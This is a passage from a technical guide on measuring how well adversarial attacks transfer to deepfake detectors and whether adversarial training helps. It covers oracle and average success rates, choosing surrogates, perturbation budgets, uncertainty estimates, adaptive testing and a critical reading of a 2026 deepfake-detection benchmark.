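| Average over surrogates | 7.21% | 19.52% | n/a |
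| Strict oracle | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Oracle with any other detector | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

An example with three surrogates shows why these measures can differ so much. Suppose attacks from each surrogate fool the target on 20% of the fakes. The oracle then depends on how much those three sets of fakes overlap.

| Fakes that get through | Average | Best single surrogate | Oracle |
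|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20% for all three surrogates | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Independent for each surrogate | 20% | 20% | 48.8% |
| A different 20% for each surrogate | 20% | 20% | 60% |

A large gap between the average and the oracle therefore means that attacks from different surrogates work on different fakes. Mamede and colleagues interpret their results this way and warn that a low average doesn't show that the target is robust.

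The oracle's success rate also rises with the number of attempts. For a target trained on one type of fake, 30 surrogates satisfy the strict rules. Each runs two attacks, so the strict oracle takes the best of 60 attempts per fake. Without the strict rules, it takes the best of 118. If 59 AutoAttack attempts each had an independent 7.21% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98.8% of the time. The observed rate is lower, at 91.9%, so it is not by itself evidence of any special weakness in the targets.

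Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a published comparison of two attacks on a chatbot. The reported success rates were 89% for the new method, which had 392 attempts at each harmful request, and 31% for the older one, which had a single attempt. If each attempt at a request had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two rates measure different things and can't show which method is better. For the same reason, an evaluator should compare oracles only when they allow the same number of attempts, and should also give that number to a simple baseline, such as random noise.

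Despite its name, the strict oracle still allows surrogates that share the target's pretraining, which was the most helpful shared property under CW-EOT. The 64.48% is therefore not an estimate for C8, where the attacker shares nothing with the defender.

### Can an attacker pick the right surrogate?

The oracle chooses an attack for each fake after seeing the target's outputs, whereas a fraudster with one attempt has to choose beforehand. Mamede and colleagues accept that their oracle figures are upper bounds for an attacker without feedback.

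Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that researchers have exaggerated the threat of transfer. They give the example of an attacker trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, who would not accept even an 80% chance of success because failure means being caught.

To test how well an attacker could predict transfer, Katzir and Elovici trained one surrogate and 100 targets to recognise handwritten digits. The models shared the same architecture, training data and training method, and differed only in their random starting values. Katzir and Elovici then made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images and measured how often each version fooled the targets. This rate varied little between versions of the same image (a standard deviation of 0.02) but much more across the whole set (0.18). They conclude that an attacker cannot know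 in advance whether a given example will fool a given target.

That conclusion matters for attackers who need near certainty, which most fraudsters probably don't. The same experiment shows that some images transfer much more easily than others, so an attacker who can identify them has better odds. *Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) ranks examples by their chance of transfer, which it estimates without access to the target. Choosing from the top of this ranking raised the attacker's success rate by up to 80% compared with choosing at random.

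Simple rules for choosing a surrogate seem to work less well. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by how well they resisted white-box attacks, and found that the ranking did not predict how well attacks prepared on them would transfer. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested 180 combinations of surrogate and attack settings on the commercial image-recognition services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. The attacks did poorly on average, and no surrogate architecture was consistently best, but some choices gave steady success, such as using FGSM against object recognition.

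The attacker can also rehearse. In one of Maho and colleagues' methods, the attacker prepares an attack on each available surrogate, tries it on the other surrogates, and keeps whichever needs the least distortion to fool them. They scored the methods with

T = (D_query − D_transfer) / (D_query − D_white)

where each D is the average distortion needed to fool the target. D_white is for a white-box attack, D_transfer is for the transfer attack, and D_query is for an attack that sends the target 2,000 queries. A score of 1 means that the transfer attack is as good as the white-box attack, and a negative score means that it is worse than the query attack. The table gives the scores for DI, the best of the three transfer attacks they tested.

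| How the attacker chooses the surrogate | T |
|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 |
| By rehearsing on the other surrogates | 0.38 |
| By rehearsing, and sending the target 200 ordinary images to see which surrogates resemble it | 0.40 |
| With perfect knowledge of the best surrogate for each image | 0.52 |

Rehearsal alone closed about 80% of the gap between random choice and perfect knowledge. Maho and colleagues tested general image classifiers, not detectors, and assumed that the attacker could use a few queries to find the smallest perturbation that fools the target. A fraudster with one attempt would do worse. Even so, the average over all surrogates probably underestimates how well a competent attacker would do.

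### The question each measure answers

An evaluator can test the rehearsing attacker directly. For each fake, the evaluator chooses the attack that fools the largest number of the attacker's other surrogates, submits it to the target once, and calculates the ASR as usual. This is the rehearsed ASR in the table.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Pairwise ASR | How often do attacks from this surrogate fool this target? |
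| Average over surrogates | How often does one attempt succeed if the attacker picks a surrogate at random? |
| Rehearsed ASR | How often does one attempt succeed if the attacker first tests the attacks on their own models? |
| Best of k | How often does at least one of k attempts succeed, if the attacker plans them all in advance? |
| Oracle | For what share of the fakes does any attack in the collection work? |

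The fraudster in the running example has three attempts per stolen identity, so the best-of-three rate is the closest match. Suppose each attempt has a 19.52% chance of success, the CW-EOT average. At least one of the three would succeed 47.9% of the time if the attempts were independent, and 58.6% of the time if no two ever worked on the same fake. The real figure is probably lower than both, because Maho and colleagues found that images that were hard for one attack tended to be hard for the others. The evaluator should run the three attempts and count the successes instead of calculating the rate from an average.

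A gang that doesn't care whose identity it uses can test hundreds of fakes beforehand and submit only the most promising. For this attacker, the evaluator can rank the fakes by how well they did in those tests and report the ASR for the top tenth.

The oracle is most useful when it is low, because there are then many fakes on which nothing in the collection works, however well the attacker chooses. A high oracle doesn't show how much fraud to expect.

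### Attack strength and perturbation budget

A low ASR may only mean that the attack was weak, so the first check is whether the attack works on its own surrogate. In the 60-detector study, AutoAttack succeeded on its surrogate 99.78% of the time and CW-EOT 99.96%. The low transfer rates were therefore not caused by attacks failing on their surrogates.

An attack can pass this check and still transfer poorly. The two attacks succeeded almost equally often on their surrogates, but CW-EOT transferred 2.7 times as often as the other. One likely reason is that CW-EOT is designed to find a perturbation that exceeds the surrogate's threshold by a set margin and survives small changes to the image. An attack that barely crosses the surrogate's threshold can fail on a target with a slightly different boundary.

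If an attack fails even on its own surrogate, the evaluator needs to know whether the model is robust or the attack is poor. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for this. The evaluator keeps most of the model but retrains its last layer to separate slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered by the full budget. The retrained model is therefore certain to have adversarial examples within the budget, and an adequate attack should find one. A random search is also run to check whether the test is too easy. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test.

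The budget affects the results as much as the choice of attack. At 8/255, AutoAttack averaged only 7.21% in the deepfake study, but *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* reports a transfer rate of 100% for many of its models at the same budget. That study used a different setting to make differences between the models visible. An evaluator can avoid depending on one budget by plotting the ASR against distortion, as Maho and colleagues do. For one of their targets, the white-box attack reached an ASR of 50% at an average change of 0.19 brightness levels per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, while the query attack needed 9.7. The attacker profile then determines which part of the curve matters.

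Two attacks with the same limit per pixel can differ in total distortion, because one may change every pixel by the full limit and the other only a few. Mao and colleagues found that transfer depended much more on the total size of the perturbation than on the largest change to any pixel. Greater total distortion may partly explain why Neekhara and colleagues' attack transferred more often when they designed it to survive shifts, rescaling and noise. Its success rate when transferred from one EfficientNet detector to another rose from 49.5% to 76.5%. The limit per pixel stayed at 16/255, but the average distortion rose from 0.0077 to 0.0135 on a scale of 0 to 1.

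Total distortion can also make a surrogate look better than it is. Maho and colleagues point out that a robust surrogate requires large perturbations, which will fool any weaker target. In Neekhara and colleagues' basic attack, the detector that needed the largest perturbations was also the best surrogate. The evaluator has to compare surrogates at equal distortion to find out whether that detector's perturbations point in a better direction or are just larger.

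### How certain is the rate?

For a single surrogate and target, the uncertainty from the choice of fakes is easy to estimate. An ASR of 20% measured on 240 fakes has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 5 points. If none of the 240 gets through, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

An average over many pairs needs a different method because, as in the DUMB grid, the pairs share models. Each detector in the 60-detector study appears in 118 of the 3,540 pairs. Mamede and colleagues therefore used a jackknife, which removes one detector at a time, both as surrogate and as target, and recalculates the result Δ. The standard error is

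SE = √( (G − 1)/G · Σ (Δ₍₋g₎ − Δ̄)² )

where G is the number of detectors, Δ₍₋g₎ is the result without detector g, and Δ̄ is the mean of these recalculated results. The 95% confidence interval is Δ ± 1.96 · SE.

Mamede and colleagues ran 19 tests. At the usual 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if there were no real effects, so they corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 19, the next by 18, and so on. Under AutoAttack, attacks from transformers on convolutional networks succeeded 2.30 points less often than attacks in the other direction, with an interval of −4.48 to −0.11. The interval excludes zero, but the corrected p-value was 0.28, so this is weak evidence that direction matters. All eight contrasts in the earlier table remained significant after the correction.

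These calculations don't account for randomness in training, because Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once. Katzir and Elovici's experiment suggests that this randomness can determine whether a given example transfers. The identity-check grid has three copies of each configuration, so the evaluator can see how much the ASR varies between copies. With only three targets, reporting all three rates is better than relying on an interval around their mean.

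## Testing whether a defence survives mismatch

If attacks on a detector have a high ASR, the defender can retrain it on attacked examples and measure the ASR again. The new ASR is harder to interpret because it also depends on whether the attacker knows about the retraining and has adapted to it.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a model and correcting it. The developer takes a batch of labelled examples and runs an attack such as PGD on the current model, which turns some fakes into versions that the model accepts as genuine. The altered fakes keep the label "fake". The developer adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on them and moves on to the next batch. Each adjustment changes the model, so the developer prepares new attacks every time. In symbols, the aim is to find the weights θ that solve

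min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an example, y its label, δ the alteration, S the set of alterations within the budget, L the model's error and E the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the correction.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) estimate that adversarial training takes eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. They also describe two variants that take less. In adversarial retraining, the developer prepares the attacked examples once, adds them to the training set and trains the model again. In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer trains normally first and finishes with some rounds on attacked examples. Below, a "hardened" detector is one trained with any of these three methods.

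### The attack mitigation rate

The attack mitigation rate (AMR) is the relative fall in ASR after a defence is added:

AMR = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before

Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked a Windows malware detector with AIMED, which edits a malicious file and checks that it still runs. AIMED got 23.75% of the malware past the original detector. Retraining on AIMED's own examples reduced the ASR to 4.76%, so the AMR was (23.75 − 4.76) / 23.75 = 80%. Retraining instead on examples from U-MoEvA2, which edits the detector's measurements without checking that a real file could produce them, raised the ASR to 24.65%, an AMR of −4%. The rise is about ten files out of a thousand, so it could easily be chance.

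The AMR is relative, so it magnifies small changes in a low ASR. A rise of two percentage points gives an AMR of −100% when the ASR starts at 2%, but −2.5% when it starts at 80%.

A detector can also get worse despite a good AMR, because a conditioned ASR leaves out the fakes that the detector misses without any attack, and hardening can increase their number. Suppose the original detector has a clean error of 5% and an ASR of 40%. It misses 5% + 95% × 40% = 43% of the attacked fakes. If the hardened version has a clean error of 30% and an ASR of 20%, it misses 30% + 70% × 20% = 44%, so more fakes get through even though the AMR is +50%.

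### Ten training strategies on the DUMB grid

Researchers usually test adversarial training on a few similar models. Marchiori and colleagues extended the DUMB grid to test whether this defence also helps under mismatch, and called the extension DUMBer. They kept the three image tasks, the 24 surrogates per task and the 13 attacks, and trained each of the 24 configurations in ten ways, which made 240 target models per task. One way was ordinary training, the baseline, and the other nine used a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% attacked images. Including the plain edits, they ran 129,600 tests.

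The table describes the nine strategies and how often each one backfired.

| Strategy | Attacked images in training | Results with negative AMR (estimate) | Average AMR when negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM at one strength | 27% | −34% |
| PGD | PGD at one strength | 17% | −36% |
| Ensemble | FGSM and PGD | 18% | −43% |
| Surrogate | As Ensemble, but prepared on other architectures | 15% | −42% |
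| Curriculum | FGSM prepared in advance, at increasing strength | 14% | −43% |
| Adaptive | Attacks prepared during training, at increasing strength | 23% | −53% |
| Plain-edit mixture | All six plain edits | 23% | −30% |
| Gaussian | Gaussian noise | 22% | −28% |
| Salt-and-pepper | Random black and white pixels | 26% | −22% |

("Adaptive" describes the training, not the attacker.) Marchiori and colleagues report that 20.53% of all results had a negative AMR, and give each strategy's share of those failures. The estimates combine these two figures, assuming the same number of results for every strategy. Performance on ordinary images barely changed, except that the ensemble strategy lowered the F1 score by 4.26% on average.

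The study set out to find which attacks are strongest overall, which training strategy protects best, how that protection varies by case, whether protection against strong attacks extends to weak ones, and when training backfires.

TIFGSM, the attack designed for transfer, was the strongest on average. BIM and RFGSM, two variants of FGSM, had an attack success rate below 5% in 24% of their tests, and blurring or a black square sometimes did better than BIM.

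Adaptive training gave the best protection, with an AMR of up to 96.69% on bikes and motorbikes, and the curriculum and surrogate strategies also did well. This comparison excludes attacks with an ASR below 20% before the defence, because small changes would distort their AMR.

Marchiori and colleagues compared the cases using only attacks with an original attack success rate of at least 40%. Training helped most against these attacks when the surrogate and the target had the same architecture. On images of men and women, it helped much less when the surrogate's and the target's data came from different sources.

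Protection against strong attacks extended only partly to weak ones. Adaptive training often reached an AMR above 60% against attacks that had originally succeeded more than 60% of the time, but most of its negative results were against weaker attacks. The mixture of plain edits gave smaller but steadier benefits and did little against the strongest attacks.

The last question, when training backfires, matters most for a defender who doesn't know the attacker. The table shows where the negative results occurred.

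| Case | Same architecture? | Share of all pairs | Share of all negative results | Chance of a negative result (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | 4.2% | 1.6% | 8% |
| C2 | Yes | 12.5% | 7.5% | 12% |
| C3 | No | 8.3% | 10.8% | 27% |
| C4 | No | 25.0% | 32.0% | 26% |
| C5 | Yes | 4.2% | 2.2% | 11% |
| C6 | Yes | 12.5% | 7.4% | 12% |
| C7 | No | 8.3% | 9.8% | 24% |
| C8 | No | 25.0% | 28.7% | 24% |

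Marchiori and colleagues report that C4 and C8 have the highest failure rates. But their percentages are shares of all failures, and these two cases contain half of the pairs. After adjusting for the number of pairs in each case, we find that the risk depends mainly on whether the architectures match. About 25% of results were negative when the architectures differed, compared with about 12% when they matched.

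Negative AMRs averaged −36%, but 73% of them involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time to begin with. For attacks that had succeeded more than 80% of the time, the average negative AMR was only −2.7%. DeepFool and Square, two of the optimised attacks, accounted for almost half of all the failures.

Some of these failures are probably noise. With 300 attacked images per test, an increase from 9 successful attacks to 12 gives an AMR of −33%, and two training runs can easily differ by that much. Marchiori and colleagues trained one model per configuration, so their results can't separate the effect of the defence from random variation between training runs. An evaluator can measure that variation by training a second ordinary model from a new random start and calculating its AMR as if it were a defence. If this second model has a negative AMR in 20% of tests, the same rate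 for the real defence is no evidence of harm.

### Why a defence can backfire

A hardened detector may have learned to recognise the training attack rather than to detect fakes better. FGSM shifts nearly every pixel by the same amount, which leaves a regular pattern. If all the altered training images carry this pattern, the detector can reduce its training error by responding to it, and gains little protection against attacks that leave other traces. If the developer altered only fakes, the detector may also start to flag genuine images with similar noise. The results above fit this explanation, since training on FGSM at one strength backfired most often, and the curriculum strategy, which varies the attack's strength, backfired about half as often.

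Even a training attack identical to the real one can do harm. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for a simple linear classifier. Each input in their model has d measurements, but only the first is informative. It equals r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the rest are random noise. The attacker can shift the first measurement, though not by enough to change the true class. If there are fewer than d − 1 training examples, the error under attack is

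Err = Φ( −(r/2 − ε) / φ )

where ε is the strength of the training attack and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The positive number φ depends on the noise, the amount of data and the strength of the attack in the test, but not on ε. A stronger training attack therefore always increases the error.

For example, suppose there are 50 training examples with 1,000 measurements each, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, r = 12, and the test attack has strength 4.5. Then φ is roughly 3. Ordinary training (ε = 0) gives an error rate under attack of Φ(−2), or about 2%. Adversarial training at the strength of the test attack gives Φ(−0.5), or about 31%.

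With so few examples, some noise measurements happen to separate the two classes in the training set. Adversarial training moves the classes closer together on the informative measurement, from 12 apart to 3 in the example. The classifier then relies more on the noise, which is useless for new inputs.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect on photographs. They trained a network to tell land birds from water birds, with an attack that darkened or brightened the bird. With 20 training images, adversarial training slightly reduced the share of predictions that changed under attack, but it raised the error on unaltered images by more, so the total error under attack went up. Adversarial training kept raising the total error until there were about 200 training images, and lowered it beyond that. When the attack was motion blur, it raised the total error with 20 images but already lowered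 it with 50.

The effect occurs only when there is little training data and the attack removes information about the class, as blurring or covering part of an object does. It probably doesn't explain the failures in DUMBer, whose models had thousands of training images. It could affect the identity-check company if the company has only twenty fakes from a new tool and trains on blurred copies of them. Repeating the training with different numbers of fakes would show whether the blurred copies help rather than harm when there is more data.

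### Can unrealistic attacks harden a detector?

Realistic attacks can be too slow for generating training examples. AIMED took 45 seconds per example, while PGD took 0.002 seconds. PGD edits the detector's measurements directly and usually produces values that no real file could have. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on quickly generated, unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks. The table shows the percentage of realistically attacked inputs that the model still classified correctly.

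| Task | Cheap attack | Realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened on cheap attack | Hardened on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | PGD | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Classifying film reviews | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Detecting Windows malware | PGD | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

FENCE changes traffic measurements but keeps them consistent with one another. DeepWordBug introduces misspellings, while TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. Training on the attack that takes less compute gave full protection in botnet detection, partial protection in review classification and almost none in malware detection.

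Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences mainly by comparing the directions in which attacks move an input. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the low-compute attacks and the realistic ones scored 0.88 for botnets, 0.89 for reviews and 0.39 for malware. Both botnet attacks mostly changed the same measurement, the number of bytes sent from one network port. Direction can't be the whole explanation, because botnets and reviews have almost the same score but very different results. For reviews, the TextFooler examples were also more varied than the DeepWordBug ones, so training on DeepWordBug covered only part of their range.

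Increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 left the results unchanged, and using four times as many misspelled reviews did not bring the model up to the level of TextFooler training. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help at a small scale, they never will. Two tasks are limited evidence for such a broad claim, but a small trial takes little compute. The identity-check company could harden a copy of its detector on a modest number of PGD examples and test it on blurred and recompressed fakes before running the full training.

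### The attacker who doesn't react

Marchiori and colleagues prepared all their optimised attacks on undefended surrogates. These attacks are fixed, meaning that the attacker neither knows about the defence nor responds to it. The results can still show a defender whether a hardened detector stops attacks already in circulation, which is useful because many fraudsters reuse tools that have worked before. But the results don't show what happens once attackers notice that their success rate has fallen.

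With a fixed attack, the attacker in C1 has the right data, architecture and balance but still works on a model without the defence, so C1 is also no longer the white-box case. A high AMR in C1 is therefore no evidence that the detector can withstand an attacker with full access.

The comparison in C1 also favours the defence. The ASR before the defence appears to come from white-box tests, so any retraining would probably lower it, even without attacked examples. A separately trained C1 surrogate avoids this problem.

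An attacker who suspects that the defender uses adversarial training can harden the surrogate the same way, without querying the target. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, measured how much this helps. They prepared attacks on four small image networks and tested those attacks on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and a hardened version of every network. The table shows how often the targets classified the attacked images correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

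| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Hardened | 26.58% | 13.16% |

With ordinary surrogates, hardening raised the targets' accuracy under attack from 33% to 48%, so an evaluator who used only those surrogates would conclude that hardening works. But when the surrogates were hardened too, the hardened targets did worse than the ordinary ones. Based on the targets' error rate, the AMR is +23% with ordinary surrogates and −18% with hardened ones.

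The likely reason is that hardened models rely on similar features. In an ostrich picture, a hardened network responded to the head, body and legs, while its ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on features that many models share should transfer better than an attack on features specific to one model. Awad and colleagues support this explanation with a few example images, so it is plausible but untested.

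The negative AMR is less certain than the advantage of hardened surrogates. Awad and colleagues hardened the networks against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel but attacked them with 16/255, well outside the defence's intended range. Their accuracy figures also include errors on unaltered images, about a third of which the hardened networks typically misclassified. Neither problem affects the comparison between surrogates on the same hardened targets, where accuracy fell from 48% to 13%. The task was to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, so the effect may not be the same size for a deepfake detector.

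### Adaptive tests and checks on the attack

In an adaptive test, the evaluator prepares the attack after finishing the defence, using whatever knowledge of the defence the attacker profile includes. An attacker who knows the general method hardens the surrogate with their own data. If the attacker has the detector itself, they attack the hardened model directly, and the attack must account for every part of the defence.

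In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) kept an image classifier unchanged and used attacks aimed at both networks to train a second network, the verifier, to reject predictions that it doesn't support. They set the threshold so that the verifier rejected about 5% of clean images, then attacked it and four simpler detectors, each with an attack designed for that detector. Of the attacks that fooled the classifier, 97 to 100% got past the simpler detectors and 51 to 57% got past the verifier. Adversarial training helped. In an experiment on one dataset, 99.8% of such attacks got past a verifier trained without attacked examples, compared with 53.8% for one trained with them.

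These attacks limited the change to each pixel, as the training attack had. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far limited the total change to the image instead, about 95% of the attacks got past the verifier on two of the three datasets. Two other attack methods that were also absent from training, but kept the per-pixel limit, gave almost the same results as the training attack. To test a defence on unfamiliar attacks, an evaluator should therefore vary the kind of change, not just the algorithm that searches for it.

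An adaptive attack can also fail because the evaluator built it badly. Zimmermann and colleagues, who test attacks by planting adversarial examples for them to find, describe two cases. One defence combined a classifier with a detector of altered images, but its original evaluation attacked only the classifier. The defence's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 99% to below 12% when the attack targeted both parts. In the other case, a coding mistake made the model behave differently during the attack. Correcting the mistake and adding attack steps reduced accuracy from 60% to 1% or less.

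For defences that include a detector, they run the planting test twice. The attack must first find planted examples that the detector accepts, then ones that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one of these tests. Passing both doesn't guarantee that an evaluation is sound. Two flawed evaluations passed the planting test. In one of them, the attack aimed away from the model's prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes.

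The evaluator can run two simpler checks on existing results. An adaptive attacker can always use the fixed attack, so an adaptive ASR below the fixed attack's means the adaptive attack needs more work. The ASR should also approach 100% as the budget grows, since an attacker with no limit could replace the fake with a genuine picture.

### The minimum report

For the identity check, a full adaptive test requires training hardened versions of all 24 models in the grid and using the three that share the detector's settings as targets. The two optimised attacks then take 24 × 3 × 2 = 144 runs from the ordinary surrogates and another 144 from the hardened ones. If that requires too much compute, the evaluator can train only the three hardened targets and three hardened C8 surrogates, which adds 18 adaptive runs to the fixed ones.

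The report should state the clean error and the false-positive rate before and after hardening, followed by the ASR for each case. The figures below are invented to show the layout. Suppose hardening raised the clean error from 6% to 8% and the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, and each test used 300 fakes.

| Case | ASR before hardening | ASR after, fixed attack | ASR after, adaptive attack | AMR, fixed | AMR, adaptive |
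|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (separately trained surrogate) | 60% | 12% | 45% | +80% | +25% |
| C4 | 20% | 8% | 18% | +60% | +10% |
| C8 | 10% | 6% | 12% | +40% | −20% |

The first ASR column should give the attacker's best result against the undefended detector, including attacks from hardened surrogates, because these can also work better on ordinary targets. The report also needs to describe the training and test attacks, their budgets, and what the adaptive attacker knew.

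The adaptive results show that this defence has a modest benefit if the fraudster obtains the supplier's data and architecture, and no clear benefit in C8, the case the company currently expects. The −20% in C8 doesn't prove harm either, because it comes from a difference of two percentage points, or about five fakes, which could easily be due to chance. The fixed results alone would have made the defence look worth buying in every case.

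## A worked reading of the 2026 deepfake benchmark

The closest published counterpart to the identity-check evaluation is a benchmark that Serrano and colleagues at the technology company Thales posted in January 2026. It applies the DUMB cases and the AMR to deepfake detectors. Its tables are detailed enough to check most of its conclusions by hand, and some of those conclusions don't hold up.

### Five detectors, three attacks, two datasets

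Serrano and colleagues trained five detectors on FaceForensics++. Xception is a general-purpose image network. UCF is designed to separate the traces common to all forgeries from those of one method, and RECCE is trained to reconstruct faces as well as classify them. SPSL and SRM use an image's frequencies and fine noise to detect forgery. The five designs date from 2017 to 2023.

The attacks were FGSM, PGD with four steps, and FPBA, which targets both pixels and frequencies and was designed to fool detectors of fake images. Each could change a pixel by at most 9/255. Serrano and colleagues generated each attack against each of the five undefended detectors, which gave 15 attacked versions of the FaceForensics++ test images. They did the same with images from Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a single face-swapping method that FaceForensics++ doesn't include. With one unaltered set from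 each dataset, there were 32 test sets.

They then retrained every detector from scratch using eleven strategies, always with 80% ordinary and 20% attacked images. Seven used attacks prepared on the detector's own architecture: each attack alone, each pair, and all three together. Three used a single attack prepared on several architectures, and the last used all three attacks on all the architectures. Counting ordinary training, each of the five detectors had 12 versions, which made 60 models and 32 × 60 = 1,920 evaluations.

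The class balance never varies, so the study has only four DUMB cases. The surrogate and the target share an architecture in C1 and C5 but not in C3 and C7. The attacked images come from FaceForensics++ in C1 and C3 and from Celeb-DF in C5 and C7. The table gives the ASR against the undefended detectors.

| Case | PGD | FGSM | FPBA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
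| C3 | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% | 68.7% |
| C5 | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| C7 | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% | 55.8% |

The next table gives the mean ASR of the three attacks after adversarial training. "Several surrogates" means the attacked training images came from more than one architecture.

| Attacks used in training | C1 | C3 | C5 | C7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
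| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several surrogates | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FGSM, several surrogates | 31.0% | 25.1% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, several surrogates | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, several surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

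Serrano and colleagues conclude that transfer remains a practical threat, because attacks still succeed about half the time across datasets. Adversarial training keeps performance on ordinary images high and greatly reduces the ASR within a dataset, but across datasets it helps little and sometimes does harm. They conclude that adversarial training is necessary but insufficient, and that it works better with more varied training attacks.

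### The attacker always has the defender's data

C5 and C7 don't have their original DUMB meaning here. Every surrogate and target was trained on FaceForensics++, so the attacker's and defender's training data match in all four cases. C5 and C7 change only the images under attack, which represent the deployment data.

The attackers in this experiment always have the defender's training set, which is realistic if both parties downloaded the same public dataset. But it means the experiment can't support the paper's statement that attackers do not need the defender's data distribution. Mamede and colleagues varied the surrogate's training data separately in their 60-detector study and found that sharing it with the target helped both of their attacks, one by 19 points.

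C5 in this study is therefore the wrong number for estimating how much protection private training data gives. It is probably too high, since an attacker without FaceForensics++ should do worse than one who has it.

### The unexplained fall in C5

Serrano and colleagues' formula for C5 uses one model as both surrogate and target. Before any adversarial training, the attack therefore seems to use the target's own gradients, as in C1. PGD's success rate falls from 99.6% on FaceForensics++ to 65.1% on Celeb-DF, even though a white-box attack should work on almost any image.

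New images alone don't usually have this effect. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, includes white-box PGD attacks on three detectors that had not trained on the benchmark's source dataset. The attacks lowered the detectors' AUC from between 0.73 and 0.94 to 0.05 or less. Those attacks used a larger budget, 16/255, and ten PGD steps instead of four. But Mamede and colleagues' white-box attacks succeeded almost every time with a budget of 8/255, slightly smaller than Serrano and colleagues' budget, on fakes that included types of manipulation absent from most detectors' training data.

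All three attacks did slightly worse in C5, where the attacker seems to have the target itself, than in C7, where the attacker has a model with a different architecture. This is also odd, because the target's own gradients gave an advantage of 10 to 26 points on FaceForensics++.

Ordinary errors can't explain the fall, because an image that the detector already misclassifies would normally count as a success and push the rate up. One possibility is that the attack mistakenly moved each image away from the detector's prediction instead of its true label. It would then correct the images that the detector had got wrong, and the ASR would equal the detector's ordinary accuracy. That would require an accuracy of 65% on Celeb-DF, which is plausible, but 99.6% on FaceForensics++, which is hard to reconcile with the detectors' average AUC of 95.4. Another possibility is that extra cropping, resizing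 or compression between the attack and the test removed part of the perturbation from the Celeb-DF images.

The code would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't link to any. A reviewer should ask for it and check which saved model prepared the C5 attacks, which labels the attack used, whether both datasets went through the same processing, and whether anyone filtered the images beforehand. Running PGD with more steps and a much larger budget would be another quick test. If it still fails on a third of the Celeb-DF images, the fault is almost certainly in the attack or the processing.

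### How much of the "half" is ordinary error?

The undefended detectors' average AUC on unaltered images is 95.4 on FaceForensics++ and 79.8 on Celeb-DF, so even without an attack they make many more mistakes on Celeb-DF. Serrano and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of attacked samples that the model misclassifies, which includes those mistakes. They cite Marchiori and colleagues for the measure, but Marchiori and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Mamede and colleagues cite Serrano and colleagues in support of this narrower definition, so researchers already disagree in print about what these numbers mean.

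The paper doesn't report the clean error at the threshold in use, and an AUC doesn't determine it, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the scores of real and fake images follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 79.8 would then mean an error of about 28% at the threshold where real and fake images are misclassified at the same rate, and an AUC of 95.4 would mean about 12%. A threshold chosen on FaceForensics++ could give an error above 28% on Celeb-DF.

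The table shows what the mean ASR of 53% in C5 would imply at different clean error rates if the attacks never accidentally corrected a detector's mistake.

| Clean error on Celeb-DF | Conditioned ASR |
|---|---|
| 20% | 41% |
| 28% | 35% |
| 40% | 22% |

The attacks may therefore have fooled the detectors on about a third or fewer of the images they would otherwise have classified correctly. The 53% doesn't show that the attacks made the detectors fail on half of the images.

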